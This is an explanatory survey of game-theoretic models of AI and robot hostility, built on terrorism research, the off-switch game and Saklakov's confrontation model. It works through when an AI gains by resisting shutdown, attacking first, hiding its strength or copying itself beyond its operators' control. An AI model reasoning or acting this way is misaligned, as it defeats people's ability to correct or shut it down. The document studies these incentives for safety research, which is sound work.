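# Game-theoretic models of how AI systems and autonomous robots might turn hostile

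## What would it mean for an AI system to be radicalized?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists developed much of it to understand markets and bargaining, and researchers who study war and terrorism use it to work out when a dispute turns violent. AI safety researchers now use it to study whether an AI system that cooperates with people today might attack them later, and what would cause it to do so. The system may control a robot, but most of the research concerns software agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. Such an agent could attack by breaking into a computer network, sabotaging a project or disabling its own off-switch.

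Some writers call this turn to hostility radicalization, a term from the study of terrorism. An agent radicalizes when its beliefs or aims grow more extreme and it becomes readier to support or use violence or sabotage. Escalation is a broader term for any step from less to more harmful conduct, and an agent can escalate without changing its aims. Much of what people fear from AI is escalation of this kind. How AI systems radicalize people and how human terrorists use robots as weapons are separate subjects with their own literatures.

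### How the word came to AI

The worry that AI systems might turn hostile predates the use of the word "radicalized" to describe them. In *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?*, Eshelman and Derrick (2015) asked readers of the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly* to consider goal-driven agents that become an adversary instead of a tool. They pointed to computer worms such as "I Love You" (2000) and "Code Red" (2001), which hurt economies and defence departments around the world. The worms did this by pursuing simple goals that humans had assigned them, without any hostile intent, emotions or politics.

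For more capable systems, Eshelman and Derrick relied on Stephen Omohundro, the founder of a think tank on intelligent systems. He had argued that a goal-driven system will resist being turned off and will gather resources at other people's expense unless its designers take special precautions. The goal can be harmless. In Eshelman and Derrick's examples, an agent shuts down a power grid that people depend on but that matters little to its own task, or manipulates a financial market to pay for satellite access.

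The word "radicalized" appeared in newspapers three years later. Weston (2018), in the *Daily Mail* article *Robots could become radicalized and commit MASS MURDER*, reported remarks that Subhash Kak, a professor of electrical and computer engineering in Oklahoma, had made to the *Daily Star*. Kak said that robots with malfunctioning brains might behave like radicalized humans, and he compared them to young people whom extremist leaders win over. He attributed the malfunction to "a bug in the code" without giving further details, and Weston added that the technology of the time did not pose this danger. The comparison fits poorly because a recruit changes his mind after persuasion, whereas a bug may be in the code from the start.

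Cook, Klein and Molas (2024) devote the last section of *Terrorist Exploitation of AI*, a concept note from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, to AI as an independent entity, either an uncontrolled weapon or a "terrorist" (their quotation marks). They are concerned that future systems that match or exceed human abilities might become a source of terror, "though not necessarily ideologically motivated". Their glossary defines radicalization as the adoption of increasingly extreme political, social or religious ideals. An AI with no ideology could therefore become a source of terror without being radicalized in their sense.

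Research on language models, the text-generating systems behind most current AI agents, uses the word differently again. *German Voter Personas Can Radicalize LLM Chatbots via the Echo Chamber Effect* (Bleick, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) applies it to chatbots that receive details about a voter and then give answers in line with that person's political views. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) set one language model to push another towards more extreme answers. Their usage comes closest to that of terrorism research. They define radicalization as a process through which beliefs become progressively more extreme, often together with a greater willingness to endorse or commit violence for them.

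### Aims, beliefs and conduct

Scholars of human terrorism have argued for years over whether radicalization should be defined by belief. Neumann (2013), in *The trouble with radicalization*, found no agreed definition and traced most of the disagreements to one ambiguity. Some people use the word for extreme beliefs and others for extreme behaviour, which he calls cognitive and behavioural radicalization. For instance, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police described only a movement from mainstream beliefs to extremist views, while the British government's definition extended to support for terrorism and, in some cases, membership of terrorist groups.

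The link between radical opinions and radical action is weak. START's *Understanding Political Radicalization*, a summary of work by the psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, describes two pyramids, one ranking people by how extreme their opinions are and the other by how far they go in action. McCauley and Moskalenko say that 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act on them, and that many people join in radical action without having radical ideas. Their later restatement, *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (2026), cites survey scales on which activism and radicalism come out as separate dimensions. In *Seeing through Troubled Water*, van Prooijen, Jelicic and colleagues (2025) argue against trying to prevent attacks by countering radical beliefs, because those beliefs are a poor guide to who will attack.

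With an AI system there is even more to pull apart, and it helps to distinguish three changes that the one word can cover.

An agent's *aims*, the outcomes its choices work towards, may change. For example, a system built to keep a warehouse running might come out of retraining aiming instead to stay switched on, whatever the consequences.

An AI system's *beliefs* may change while its aims stay the same. The warehouse system might come to believe that its operators will replace it next week, or that nobody reads the security logs. Either belief could make sabotage seem worthwhile when it had not before.

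An AI's conduct may also change while its aims stay the same. Such an AI had hostile, or merely different, aims all along and acts on them once it has the chance. Researchers call an AI misaligned when its aims conflict with those of the people responsible for it. A misaligned AI can behave well for a long time if bad behaviour would not yet further its aims. Eshelman and Derrick's goal-driven agents fit this description, as does Kak's robot if the bug gave it the wrong goal from the start. If the bug makes the robot lash out at random, game theory is of little use, since it assumes that players choose acts for their results.

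Game theory and the literature on radicalization use the word "belief" differently. In game theory, a belief is the probability that a player assigns to some fact, such as a 30 percent chance that the operators will shut it down. In the literature on radicalization, a belief is often a conviction about how the world ought to be or how much some cause matters. Someone who decides that a cause is worth killing for has not learned a new fact. A psychologist would describe this as a change of belief, but in game theory it is a change in the person's aims.

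The distinction is even less clear for language models. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent built on such a model has no explicit variable for its stance. In each round, the agent generates a response from a text that combines its instructions, its memory of earlier rounds, the current task and any messages from other agents. A new "belief" may then be only a few more lines in the agent's memory, which an operator could delete. Retraining instead changes the model's internal parameters, and such a change is likely to be harder to find and reverse.

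Game theory handles some of the three changes better than others. It represents a player's aims as payoffs, numbers that rank how good each outcome is for that player. Payoffs are part of what defines a game, so changing them creates a different game. The theory can describe how to play the old game and the new one, but not how a player gets from one to the other. Changes of belief are easier to model because probability theory supplies a rule for revising an estimate when evidence comes in. Game theory was built to explain why the same player acts differently in different circumstances, so its predictions are best when a player's conduct changes but its aims don't, which is the change that the word "radicalization" fits least.

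### A game between a human and an AI

A small example introduces most of the terms. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) describes a game between a human authority and a powerful AI. The human either trusts the AI and lets it run, or preempts it by trying to shut it down. The AI either cooperates or fights for control. Saklakov states most of the payoffs in words such as "high" and "very low", so the numbers below are illustrative, but they keep his ordering of the human's outcomes. Each cell lists the human's payoff first, then the AI's.

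| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Human trusts** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Human preempts** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the human trusts the AI, the AI gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by fighting, so its best response is to cooperate. If the human preempts, the AI gets 0 by cooperating, which here means not resisting, and 1 by fighting, so its best response is to fight. The payoffs are symmetric, so the human's best response is to trust an AI that cooperates (3 against 2) and preempt one that fights (1 against 0).

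A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own. This game has two, one where the human trusts and the AI cooperates, and one where the human preempts and the AI fights. Both players are worse off in the second, but neither can do better by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this kind of game a Stag Hunt. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests that puts AI models into classic games, uses the Stag Hunt to represent the adoption of safe practices, which benefits those who adopt them only if others do too. It uses the Prisoner's Dilemma for capability races and Chicken for brinkmanship.

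Suppose instead that the AI would rather take control from a trusting human than keep cooperating. Its two payoffs in the top row swap, so it gets 3 for fighting and 2 for cooperating. Fighting is now better for the AI whatever the human does, which makes it a *dominant strategy*. A human who knows this will preempt, and the peaceful equilibrium disappears. Both sides end up with 1, though mutual restraint would have given the human 3 and the AI 2. Saklakov proves more generally that if an AI loses nothing by attempting a takeover, no stable peaceful equilibrium exists.

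Changing the bottom row of the original table so that the AI gets 1 for accepting a shutdown and 0 for resisting one makes cooperation its dominant strategy. The human's best response is then to trust it, and only the peaceful equilibrium is left. AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it would rather accept a shutdown than resist one.

People rarely know which of these AIs they face. Game theorists call this a difference of *type*, which a player knows about itself and others must infer. Before seeing any behaviour, the human has a *prior belief*, which assigns a probability to each type. Let *q* be the probability that the AI is the hostile type, for which fighting is dominant. Otherwise, it is the AI of the original table and will cooperate if trusted. Trusting the AI then gives the human an average payoff of 3(1 − *q*), and preempting gives 2(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 2 − *q*. Trust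 is better only while *q* is below one half. (The exact threshold depends on the illustrative numbers, because once probabilities are involved, the gaps between payoffs matter as well as their order.) Above one half the human preempts, and a peaceable AI that expects this does best to fight, so it ends up in a conflict because of what people believe about AIs in general.

The robot can also be uncertain about the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) studies a model in which a robot decides whether to let a human turn it off. The paper treats the human as a rational player whose preferences the robot does not know, and calculates the robot's best action for any belief it might hold about those preferences.

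The *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a player values the next period relative to this one. A payoff of 1 in every period forever is worth 10 today to a player with a discount factor of 0.9, and 100 to a player with a factor of 0.99. A more patient AI, meaning one with a higher discount factor, has more to lose by ending a long and profitable cooperation, but it also has more to gain from an attack that would permanently free it from the risk of shutdown.

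The same small game shows how different causes can produce the same act. Suppose the AI in the original table believes that the human will trust it with probability 0.6. Its expected payoff is 1.8 from cooperating and 1.6 from fighting, so it cooperates. If that probability falls to 0.4, the payoffs become 1.2 and 1.4, and it fights because its beliefs have changed, even though its aims have not. If instead its payoff for fighting a trusting human rises from 2 to 4, it may fight even while it expects trust. Retraining may have given it new aims, or it may have kept the same aims and become strong enough to win a fight it would once have lost. In all of these cases, someone who watches only the AI's behaviour sees it cooperate and then attack.

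### What a trajectory is

Neumann reports that no one who studies radicalization believes people become extremists overnight. He cites the psychologist David Mandel, who says radicalization is to extremism as velocity is to position. Game models also describe change over time, but usually not a slow hardening of views.

In a game with many rounds, the trajectory is a *path of play*, the sequence of moves that the players' strategies produce. A strategy is a complete plan for every situation that could arise, so a betrayal in round fifty may have been part of the plan from round one. Other models reduce the trajectory to a *date of attack*. In Saklakov's model, the risk of shutdown and the cost of a takeover never change, and he concludes that the AI should attack at once or not at all. He grants that the analysis becomes more complex if waiting would make the AI stronger or lower the cost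 of a takeover. It is more realistic to assume that an AI's abilities grow, so his result is of little use for predicting when a real system would act.

With large populations, the trajectory is the share of agents attacking at each moment. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (Graber, 2026) uses this approach to model the July 2026 incident in which 684 of about 1,200 AI agents on a shared message board attacked an outside company. Each agent in the model weighs attacking against waiting, and the share of attackers rises when public discoveries change the value of an attack. The share can rise steeply, as it would if hostility were contagious, even though no agent's goals have changed.

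No published game-theoretic model appears to predict AI radicalization under that name. Saklakov describes a "confrontation" between an AI whose aims are fixed from the start and the humans who might shut it down, and Graber describes a decision to attack. The studies that do use terms like "radical" or "extremist" are experiments. Seckin and colleagues measure answers to questionnaires, while Chen and colleagues instruct their extremist agents never to change their views, so only the rest of the group shifts. A theory of how an AI turns hostile has to draw on models built for other purposes, the oldest of which concern human terrorists.

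## What do game models of human terrorism say about escalation?

Economists have modelled terrorists as rational players since the late 1970s, and many more models followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. Researchers built some to predict where a determined attacker will strike. Others explain how a government can judge a group's strength from its early attacks, or why a crackdown sometimes leaves a group with more recruits. All these models concern human groups, and some of their assumptions fail for AI systems.

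### Guards and targets

A *security game* has two players, a defender with too few guards to protect everything and an attacker who chooses a target. The defender moves first and commits to a *mixed strategy*, which assigns a probability to each way of placing the guards. The attacker learns the probabilities, but not where the guards will be on a given day, and picks the target with the highest average payoff. A game in which one player commits first and the other observes the commitment before acting is called a Stackelberg game. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) says the usual justification for this model is that a defender has to act every day, while an attacker can watch for some time before acting.

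Suppose one guard protects two targets, worth 10 and 4 to the attacker if unguarded and nothing if guarded. If the guard always stands at the first, the attacker hits the second and gets 4. If the guard tosses a coin to choose, the attacker hits the first and gets 5 on average. The guard's best schedule makes both targets equally attractive. When the guard covers the first target with probability *p*, attacking it yields 10(1 − *p*) on average, and attacking the second yields 4*p*, because the second is unguarded whenever the guard is at the first. These are equal at *p* = 10/14, where the attacker averages about 2.9 from either target.

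In the standard game the attacker must attack a target, so the model predicts where an attack will happen but not whether one will. Giving the attacker the option not to attack turns the game into a simple model of escalation. The guard's schedule prevents an attack if peace is worth 3 to the attacker, but not if it is worth only 2. The schedule also fails if the second target's value rises to 10, because the attacker can then get 5 on average whatever the guard does. Neither change requires the attacker to have new aims. For example, the second target may hold more money than it used to.

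Stronger defences do not always reduce violence. *Games and Terrorism* (Sandler and Siqueira, 2008), a survey of the field, describes models in which the attacker responds to better protection by increasing its effort, up to a limit, and the two sides end up in an arms race. The survey also reports that a defender often gains by publicizing its precautions, because attackers who know which targets are well protected may turn to less valuable ones.

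Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) point out in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that the defender has to know the attacker's payoffs, but the attacker needs to know only the defender's guard schedule. They also considered attackers who strike without watching first, perhaps because the guards are undercover. If any guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover just part of it, the defender's best schedule against an attacker who watches first is also an equilibrium strategy when both sides move at once, so the defender does not need to know whether the attacker is watching. This result does not hold in general when an attacker can hit several targets at once, which seriously limits its use for AI systems that run as many copies.

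Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used security games to schedule checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service has used them to assign marshals to flights. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) credits such systems with saving the US government more than $100 million. The savings are a reason to use the software, but they provide little evidence about whether real attackers behave as the games assume.

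Changes in security provide better evidence. In January 1973, airports in the United States and elsewhere installed metal detectors. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) shows that skyjackings fell steeply over the next three years while other hostage-taking rose. Terrorists switched mainly to kidnappings, which caused more casualties than skyjackings in the 1970s, so protecting planes may have made hostage-taking more violent. When the United States fortified its embassies, attackers turned to diplomats outside the compounds. Hijackers also later got past the metal detectors with plastic guns and bottles of supposedly flammable liquid.

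Attackers therefore respond to guards, as the models predict, but costs and guards alone explain less about why different groups choose different targets. Wright (2017) studied terrorism in Western Europe between 1965 and 2005 and found that ideology was the only consistent predictor of target choice under strategic constraints. A modeller can account for this by giving each group its own payoffs, but must then learn what each group values before predicting its targets.

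### What an early attack reveals

In *Terrorism and signalling* (Lapan and Sandler, 1993), a terrorist group wants a concession from a government that does not know what resources the group has. In the first period, the group decides how much to spend on attacks. The government observes the damage, revises its estimate of the group's strength, and either concedes or resists. If it resists, the group can use whatever resources it has left in the second period. This is a *signalling game*, in which an informed player acts and an uninformed player infers the informed player's type (here, the group's strength) from that action.

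Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, explain that a drawn-out campaign makes sense only while the government is unsure how strong the group is. If the government knew the group was strong enough to win eventually, it would concede at once to avoid the damage. A group that knew it could not win would give up or use all its resources at the start.

In one equilibrium of the game, the government concedes to any group whose early attacks reach a threshold. As an illustration, suppose the threshold is 3 and the group has 2, 4 or 10 units of resources. The weakest type cannot reach the threshold. The other two both use 3 units, so the government cannot tell whether its opponent has 1 left or 7. Game theorists call this *partial pooling* because some types behave alike while others can be identified by their behavior. If the two stronger types are equally likely and each remaining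 unit does one unit of damage, the government can expect an average of 4 units of damage if it resists. It should concede if doing so would cause less harm than that, though it may regret conceding if the group had only 1 unit left.

Sandler and Arce report that the government prefers this outcome to one in which it never surrenders, and that intelligence is valuable because it makes such regrets less likely. Governments find it hard to keep a pledge never to concede, even though such a pledge might seem to remove the reward for violence. The Reagan administration, for example, traded arms for American hostages in 1985 and 1986 despite its official policy against concessions.

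A government can also be wrong about what a group wants. *Terrorist Signalling and the Value of Intelligence* (Arce and Sandler, 2007) models a government that does not know whether a group is political or militant. The government may concede to a political group that would not have attacked again, or refuse a militant group that then attacks at a higher level.

Some groups do better by looking weak. *Look like the innocent flower, but be the serpent under't* (Hendel 2012) models a group that wants as many members as possible at the end of two periods. Successful attacks attract recruits. The group can carry out a small attack within one period, but a big one takes both periods to prepare. After the first period, the government decides how much to spend on stopping the next attack. A large group therefore has a reason to imitate a small one, so that the government does not disrupt its preparations.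 The government may even do best to spend more after a quiet first period than after a small attack, because a small attack can suggest that the group is not capable of a big one. *Counterterrorism Policy in an Uncertain World*, by Tiberiu Dragu and a co-author, supports this logic with a model in which a successful attack is more likely when the government expects a weak group.

Hendel's real-world evidence is suggestive at best. His examples include German right-wing terrorists who murdered foreign shop owners without publicly claiming responsibility. A strong group's best first move in his model is the opposite of its best first move in Lapan and Sandler's, so an analyst has to know whether the group wants concessions or recruits before either model is of much use.

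### When a crackdown brings recruits

*Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Rosendorff and Sandler, 2004) models a government that chooses how aggressively to pursue a terrorist group, which then chooses between a normal attack and a large-scale "spectacular". Harsher measures, such as raids and arrests, weaken the group directly but can also increase grievances, which bring in recruits. Sandler and Siqueira call this a dilemma because a response that is too weak or too strong makes spectaculars more likely. Governments tend to choose harsh measures when they expect heavy losses from terrorism and when extra force costs them little.

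*The Propaganda of the Deed* (Bueno de Mesquita and Dickson, 2007) models a conflict in which the extremists move first. An extremist faction competes with a moderate one for the support of a population, and it considers attacking the government to provoke a crackdown. The crackdown can drive people to the extremists by damaging the economy or by changing what people believe about the government's motives. Someone who thought the government meant well may change their mind after soldiers wreck the neighbourhood to catch a few militants. The provocation can also fail to win support. Of all these models, this one comes closest to radicalization in the ordinary sense, but members of the population radicalize while the extremists' aims stay the same.

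In April 1986, the United States bombed Libya in retaliation for an attack on a West Berlin discotheque, using air bases in Britain. According to Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, attacks on US and British interests jumped during the next three months and returned to their earlier average in about a year. The rise may have been a backlash, but because it was so brief, it could also have come from groups carrying out planned attacks early. Dugan and Chenoweth, in *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, examined Israeli actions towards Palestinians from 1987 to 2004. Repressive actions were either unrelated to terrorism or followed by more of it, which is hard to explain if punishment simply makes violence less attractive.

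Using data on Western Europe from 1950 to 2004, Carter (2012), in *Provocation and the Strategy of Terrorist and Guerrilla Attacks*, found that groups used guerrilla attacks to provoke forceful responses and terrorist attacks to avoid them. Groups also avoided provoking responses that would do them too much damage. These results support the assumption that militants anticipate what a government will do, but count against the idea that terrorism is generally meant to provoke a crackdown.

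All of these studies examine past violence. They can show whether attacks rose or fell as a model predicts, which is a much easier test than forecasting when a particular group will turn violent.

### Are militants rational?

*Terrorism Is Not About Terror* uses political scientist Max Abrahms's work to argue that the view of terrorism as strategic is false in almost every respect. If terrorism rarely achieves its political aims, a rational group should give it up. Political Violence at a Glance's *Rethinking Terrorism as a Strategy of Provocation* describes an explanation by Abrahms and a co-author, in which weak leaders lose control of their foot soldiers, who then attack civilians indiscriminately. That explanation is a problem for any model that treats the group as a single player.

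Kydd and Walter dispute the premise, arguing that terrorism often works and citing the US withdrawal from Lebanon after the 1983 bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut. Coe, Schram and Yoo (2024), in *Terrorism Works, for Its Supporters*, accept that terrorists seldom get the policies they want but argue that their supporters may get the policies they themselves want. A government can make concessions that satisfy the supporters, who then give less, which makes the terrorists easier to defeat. Another explanation, proposed in the Political Violence at a Glance article, is that attacks help a group recruit. Each of these explanations is plausible for some groups, but a theorist who chooses a group's goal after seeing its attack can make almost any attack look rational.

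Sandler and Arce's better reply is that game theory requires only that players pursue some goal within their constraints. Terrorists' switch from skyjacking to kidnapping after metal detectors were introduced in 1973 suggests that they do. This is good support for security games, which need attackers to change their plans when an attack becomes harder. Signalling games also need a group to work out what the government will infer from each attack, and the switch isn't evidence that groups do this. Researchers have also relaxed the assumption that attackers choose perfectly, as in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021).

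### From militants to AI systems

Kim and colleagues propose security games as a tool for AI safety. A developer could use them to decide which training data to audit, which areas reviewers should test most before release, and which model to trust with which task. The attacker in these games is either a person who corrupts data or exploits weak spots, or a stand-in for the worst failure that could occur. Kim and colleagues explicitly avoid treating the AI model as an agent. They come closest to modeling an AI attacker when they suggest using security games to allocate oversight in AI control, which tries to limit the harm a misaligned system could do.

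Security games in which a robot or AI attacks for aims of its own are hard to find. Robots in this literature also appear as targets or as hijacked weapons. In *Multi-Robot Coordination Induced in an Adversarial Graph-Traversal Game* (Berneburg, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a team of robots crosses dangerous ground while an adversary changes the routes to make the journey as difficult as possible. *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) warns that an attacker could turn a self-driving car or a service robot into a deadly weapon. The robot then does the damage, but the payoffs in the game belong to the hijacker. The same would be true of a captured robot that stayed with its team to sabotage it.

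Such a model is easy to write down, though. Let the targets be a company's security system, worth 10 to a misaligned AI, and its customer database, worth 4, and let the guard be a reviewer who can check only one of them at a time. If the AI can attack only one target, the reviewer's best schedule is the same as before. If two copies of the AI attack both targets at once and their gains add up, they get 10(1 − *p*) + 4*p*, or 10 − 6*p*, where *p* is the probability that the reviewer checks the security system. The random schedule that was best against a single attacker leaves them about 5.7. The reviewer does better by always checking the security system, which leaves them 4.

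Copies also make an AI harder to weaken. In Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's model, raids and arrests reduce the resources that a group can devote to attacks. Deleting one copy of an AI achieves little if the others can replace it within minutes. Cutting off the computers that run all the copies would weaken the AI far more than a typical raid weakens a human group, as long as the operators still control those computers.

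An AI also has different information from a human attacker. A system that starts each task without memory of earlier ones cannot study a reviewer's habits for weeks, though it may have read about the company's monitoring in its training data. Developers can test an AI with thousands of staged opportunities to attack, which no government can do with a terrorist group. These tests are useful only if the AI behaves the same way in them as it would elsewhere, and Kim and colleagues note that models can behave differently under evaluation.

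The possibility of shutdown changes the signalling game even more. In Lapan and Sandler's model, the group survives its first attacks and can threaten more. An AI that its operators will switch off after its first hostile act has no second period in which to benefit from a show of strength. It is more like Hendel's growing group, which stays quiet while it prepares something big. People therefore can't count on small attacks to warn them of a serious one. If an AI had already copied itself onto computers outside its operators' control, it could survive the response to its first attack, and Lapan and Sandler's model would fit it better.

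In these models, a government can punish violence or reward peace, but it has to take the militants' aims as given. An AI's developers can try to change its aims by retraining it, and if they succeed, they face an opponent with different aims. But if the retraining fails and they don't notice, they may trust a system that still has its old aims and now has better evidence of what the developers intend to do to it.

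The crackdown models depend on a sympathetic public, and an AI may not have one. Rosendorff and Sandler's model relies on aggrieved people who can join the group, while Coe and colleagues' model relies on supporters who will contribute resources. If a shutdown creates no recruits, the main argument against a harsh response no longer applies. An operator would still have to consider the harm of shutting down a harmless system by mistake.

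In Bueno de Mesquita and Dickson's model, a crackdown can radicalize the public by changing its view of the government's motives. Other AI systems that learned humans had shut down well-behaved systems might likewise become more confident that humans would preempt them. In the confrontation game adapted from Saklakov, even a peaceable AI does best to fight once it considers preemption likely enough. For shutdowns to have this effect, an AI would need to find out how people had treated other systems, for example from its training data or messages from other agents, and it would have to care about being shut down itself.

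## When would an AI gain by striking first?

An AI could have a reason to resist shutdown even without a survival instinct, because it cannot pursue its goal once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, found that a machine could still have a reason to leave its off-switch alone, provided it is unsure what people want from it.

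### A robot that can disable its off-switch

In the off-switch game, a robot is considering an action, such as booking an expensive trip for its owner. It can act at once without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action's value to the human may be positive or negative, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows the value but cannot write it down as an instruction. The robot's payoff is the same as the human's, but the robot has only a probability estimate of it.

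Suppose the robot thinks the trip is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Booking it at once yields 2 on average. If the robot waits, and the human always chooses correctly, the human will allow a good trip and stop a bad one, so waiting yields 0.6 × 10, or 6, on average. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a human who never errs, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Waiting helps because the human's choice depends on whether the trip is good. A random fault that disabled the robot 40 percent of the time would not help it, because the fault would be as likely to stop a good trip as a bad one.

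A robot that is sure the trip is worth 10 has nothing to learn by waiting for the human. Waiting is also worth 10 if the human never errs, but less if the human might press the switch by mistake. That possibility gives the robot a reason to disable the switch.

Humans make mistakes, so a robot should sometimes ignore them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let its passenger switch it off. Wängberg and colleagues extend the analysis to any rate of human error. If the human in the trip example chooses wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which beats acting at once only if *e* is below 0.4. A robot that is 95 percent sure the trip is good will stop asking once the human errs more than 5 percent of the time. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, as here, the robot keeps its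 off-switch only while the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. This makes a machine harder to control if its judgement is better than that of the people in charge of it.

A human can also be wrong through ignorance. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and colleagues, who found that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. For example, a robot that can see a gas leak its operator can't may expect the operator to stop it at the wrong moment. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates a preference, and the robot uses it to estimate what the human wants. When the human reasons imperfectly, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants, and even then it may not.

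Designers can't make a robot as unsure as possible about its objective, because it would then ask the human too often to be of much use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that in their game the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about the objective. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide whether to act.

The result of the off-switch game does not carry over to a misaligned AI. The robot in the game wants whatever the human wants, so it learns something about its own payoff when the human presses the switch. An AI that wants something else learns only that it is about to fail. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) treats this as a general divide between agents. The chance of a human override lowers the value of almost every plan for an agent that considers its goal settled and expects no useful correction from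 people, while an agent that is unsure of its goal does better to keep the override, under conditions like those of the off-switch game.

Clark cautions that the argument gives the direction of an incentive but not its size, and that an AI could respond to it without attacking anyone. It might comply, make itself indispensable, or influence the few people who can override it. Even an AI that wanted people to flourish could gain from such influence. Clark also cites the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who argues that if an agent's desires were picked at random, we should give no better than even odds that it would act to promote its own survival. Clark replies that any goal that takes time to achieve makes an early shutdown a loss. This answers Gallow for agents with such goals, but the loss could still be too small to justify an attack.

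### How much an AI would pay to escape shutdown

Saklakov quantifies the incentive to strike first with a model in which an AI earns a reward *r* in every step that it is running. At each step, humans shut it down with probability *p*, after which it earns nothing. The AI values the next step at *g* times the current one, where *g* is its discount factor. It can also attack, which subtracts a one-time amount *C* from its reward but prevents anyone from shutting it down afterward.

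If the AI cooperates, it earns *r* now. It earns *r* in the next step only if it is still running, so that step is worth *g*(1 − *p*)*r* today, the one after is worth *g*²(1 − *p*)²*r*, and so on. These terms add up to *r*/(1 − *g*(1 − *p*)). If it attacks, it pays *C*, gives up the current step's reward and then collects *gr* + *g*²*r* + …, which adds up to *gr*/(1 − *g*). Attacking therefore pays if

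*gr*/(1 − *g*) − *C* > *r*/(1 − *g*(1 − *p*)).

With *g* = 0.99, *p* = 0.01 and *r* = 1, the left side is 99 − *C* and the right side is about 50.25. The AI does better by attacking if *C* is less than 48.75, or nearly 49 steps' worth of reward. The threshold is this high because the one-in-a-hundred risk of shutdown recurs at every step, which cuts the value of the AI's future roughly in half. The first, third and fourth rows below are Saklakov's examples, and the others apply his formula to lower shutdown risks.

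| Discount factor | Shutdown risk per step | Value of cooperating | Attack pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25 | 48.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 90.99 | 8.01 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.26 | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.33 | never pays |
| 0.99 | 0 | 100 | never pays |

A patient AI has more reason to attack than an impatient one. If the risk of shutdown is 1 percent per step, attacking is worthwhile only if the discount factor is above about 0.91, even if attacking would lose the AI nothing. These figures depend on how long a step is, since a 1 percent risk every day means a 97 percent chance of shutdown within a year. Saklakov uses them as illustrations and does not estimate them for any real system.

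The table is hard to reconcile with his broader claim that a misaligned AI will almost always have an incentive to take control, which he bases on a theorem by Turner and colleagues about agents that keep their options open. Under his own thresholds, a misaligned AI does better by cooperating if it is impatient or would lose too much by attacking. He also defines an aligned AI as one that would lose an enormous amount by attacking, so his conclusion that it never attacks follows from the definition alone.

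### Three assumptions that drive the result

Saklakov assumes that an attack always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability *s* and that failure leaves the AI with nothing. With the first row's numbers, the AI then gains by attacking if 99*s* − *C* is more than 50.25. It needs a better than 52 percent chance of success if *C* is 1, and a better than 71 percent chance if *C* is 20. An AI that runs on hardware it doesn't control, and that many people could disconnect, may have a much lower chance than either.

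He also holds the shutdown risk fixed whatever the AI does. If the risk is zero, cooperating is worth 100 and attacking is worth 99 minus the AI's losses from the attack, so attacking is never better. The AI's only motive to attack is the risk of shutdown, so the forecast depends on whether cooperating lowers that risk. If a good record persuaded operators to cut it from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the largest losses the AI would accept from an attack would fall from 48.75 to about 8. An attack with losses of 1 would then need a 93 percent chance of success to be worthwhile. But a good record may not help much, because software companies retire programs that work well when a better version comes along. An AI that expected this would face the same risk however well it behaved.

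In *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, a reply to Saklakov, Potapov (2026) argues that the shutdown risk, what the AI would lose by attacking and the reward for cooperating would all change over time. He imagines an AI that gradually builds its own industry in space. At first it depends on human factories and energy, so an attack would be ruinous and it has much to gain from cooperating. As its dependence falls, so does its exposure to shutdown, and it never has to fight. Potapov argues this informally and does not solve a model with changing values. If he is right, the outcome is peaceful but not obviously safe, because the shutdown risk falls as people lose the ability to turn the AI off, and an attack would have the same result.

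The last assumption is that shutdown is permanent. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026), a paper on how the law could reconcile rights for AI with human safety, distinguishes a kill-switch, which destroys a system, from an off-switch, which suspends it and stores everything needed to resume. If every shutdown in Saklakov's model lasted ten steps and the AI then carried on as before, cooperating would be worth about 91 instead of 50, and attacking would be the better choice only if the AI lost less than about 7.6 in the attack. But the AI would have to believe that its operators would restart it with the same goals. If they retrained it first, the restarted system might do nothing to advance the original goals.

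### When both sides can attack

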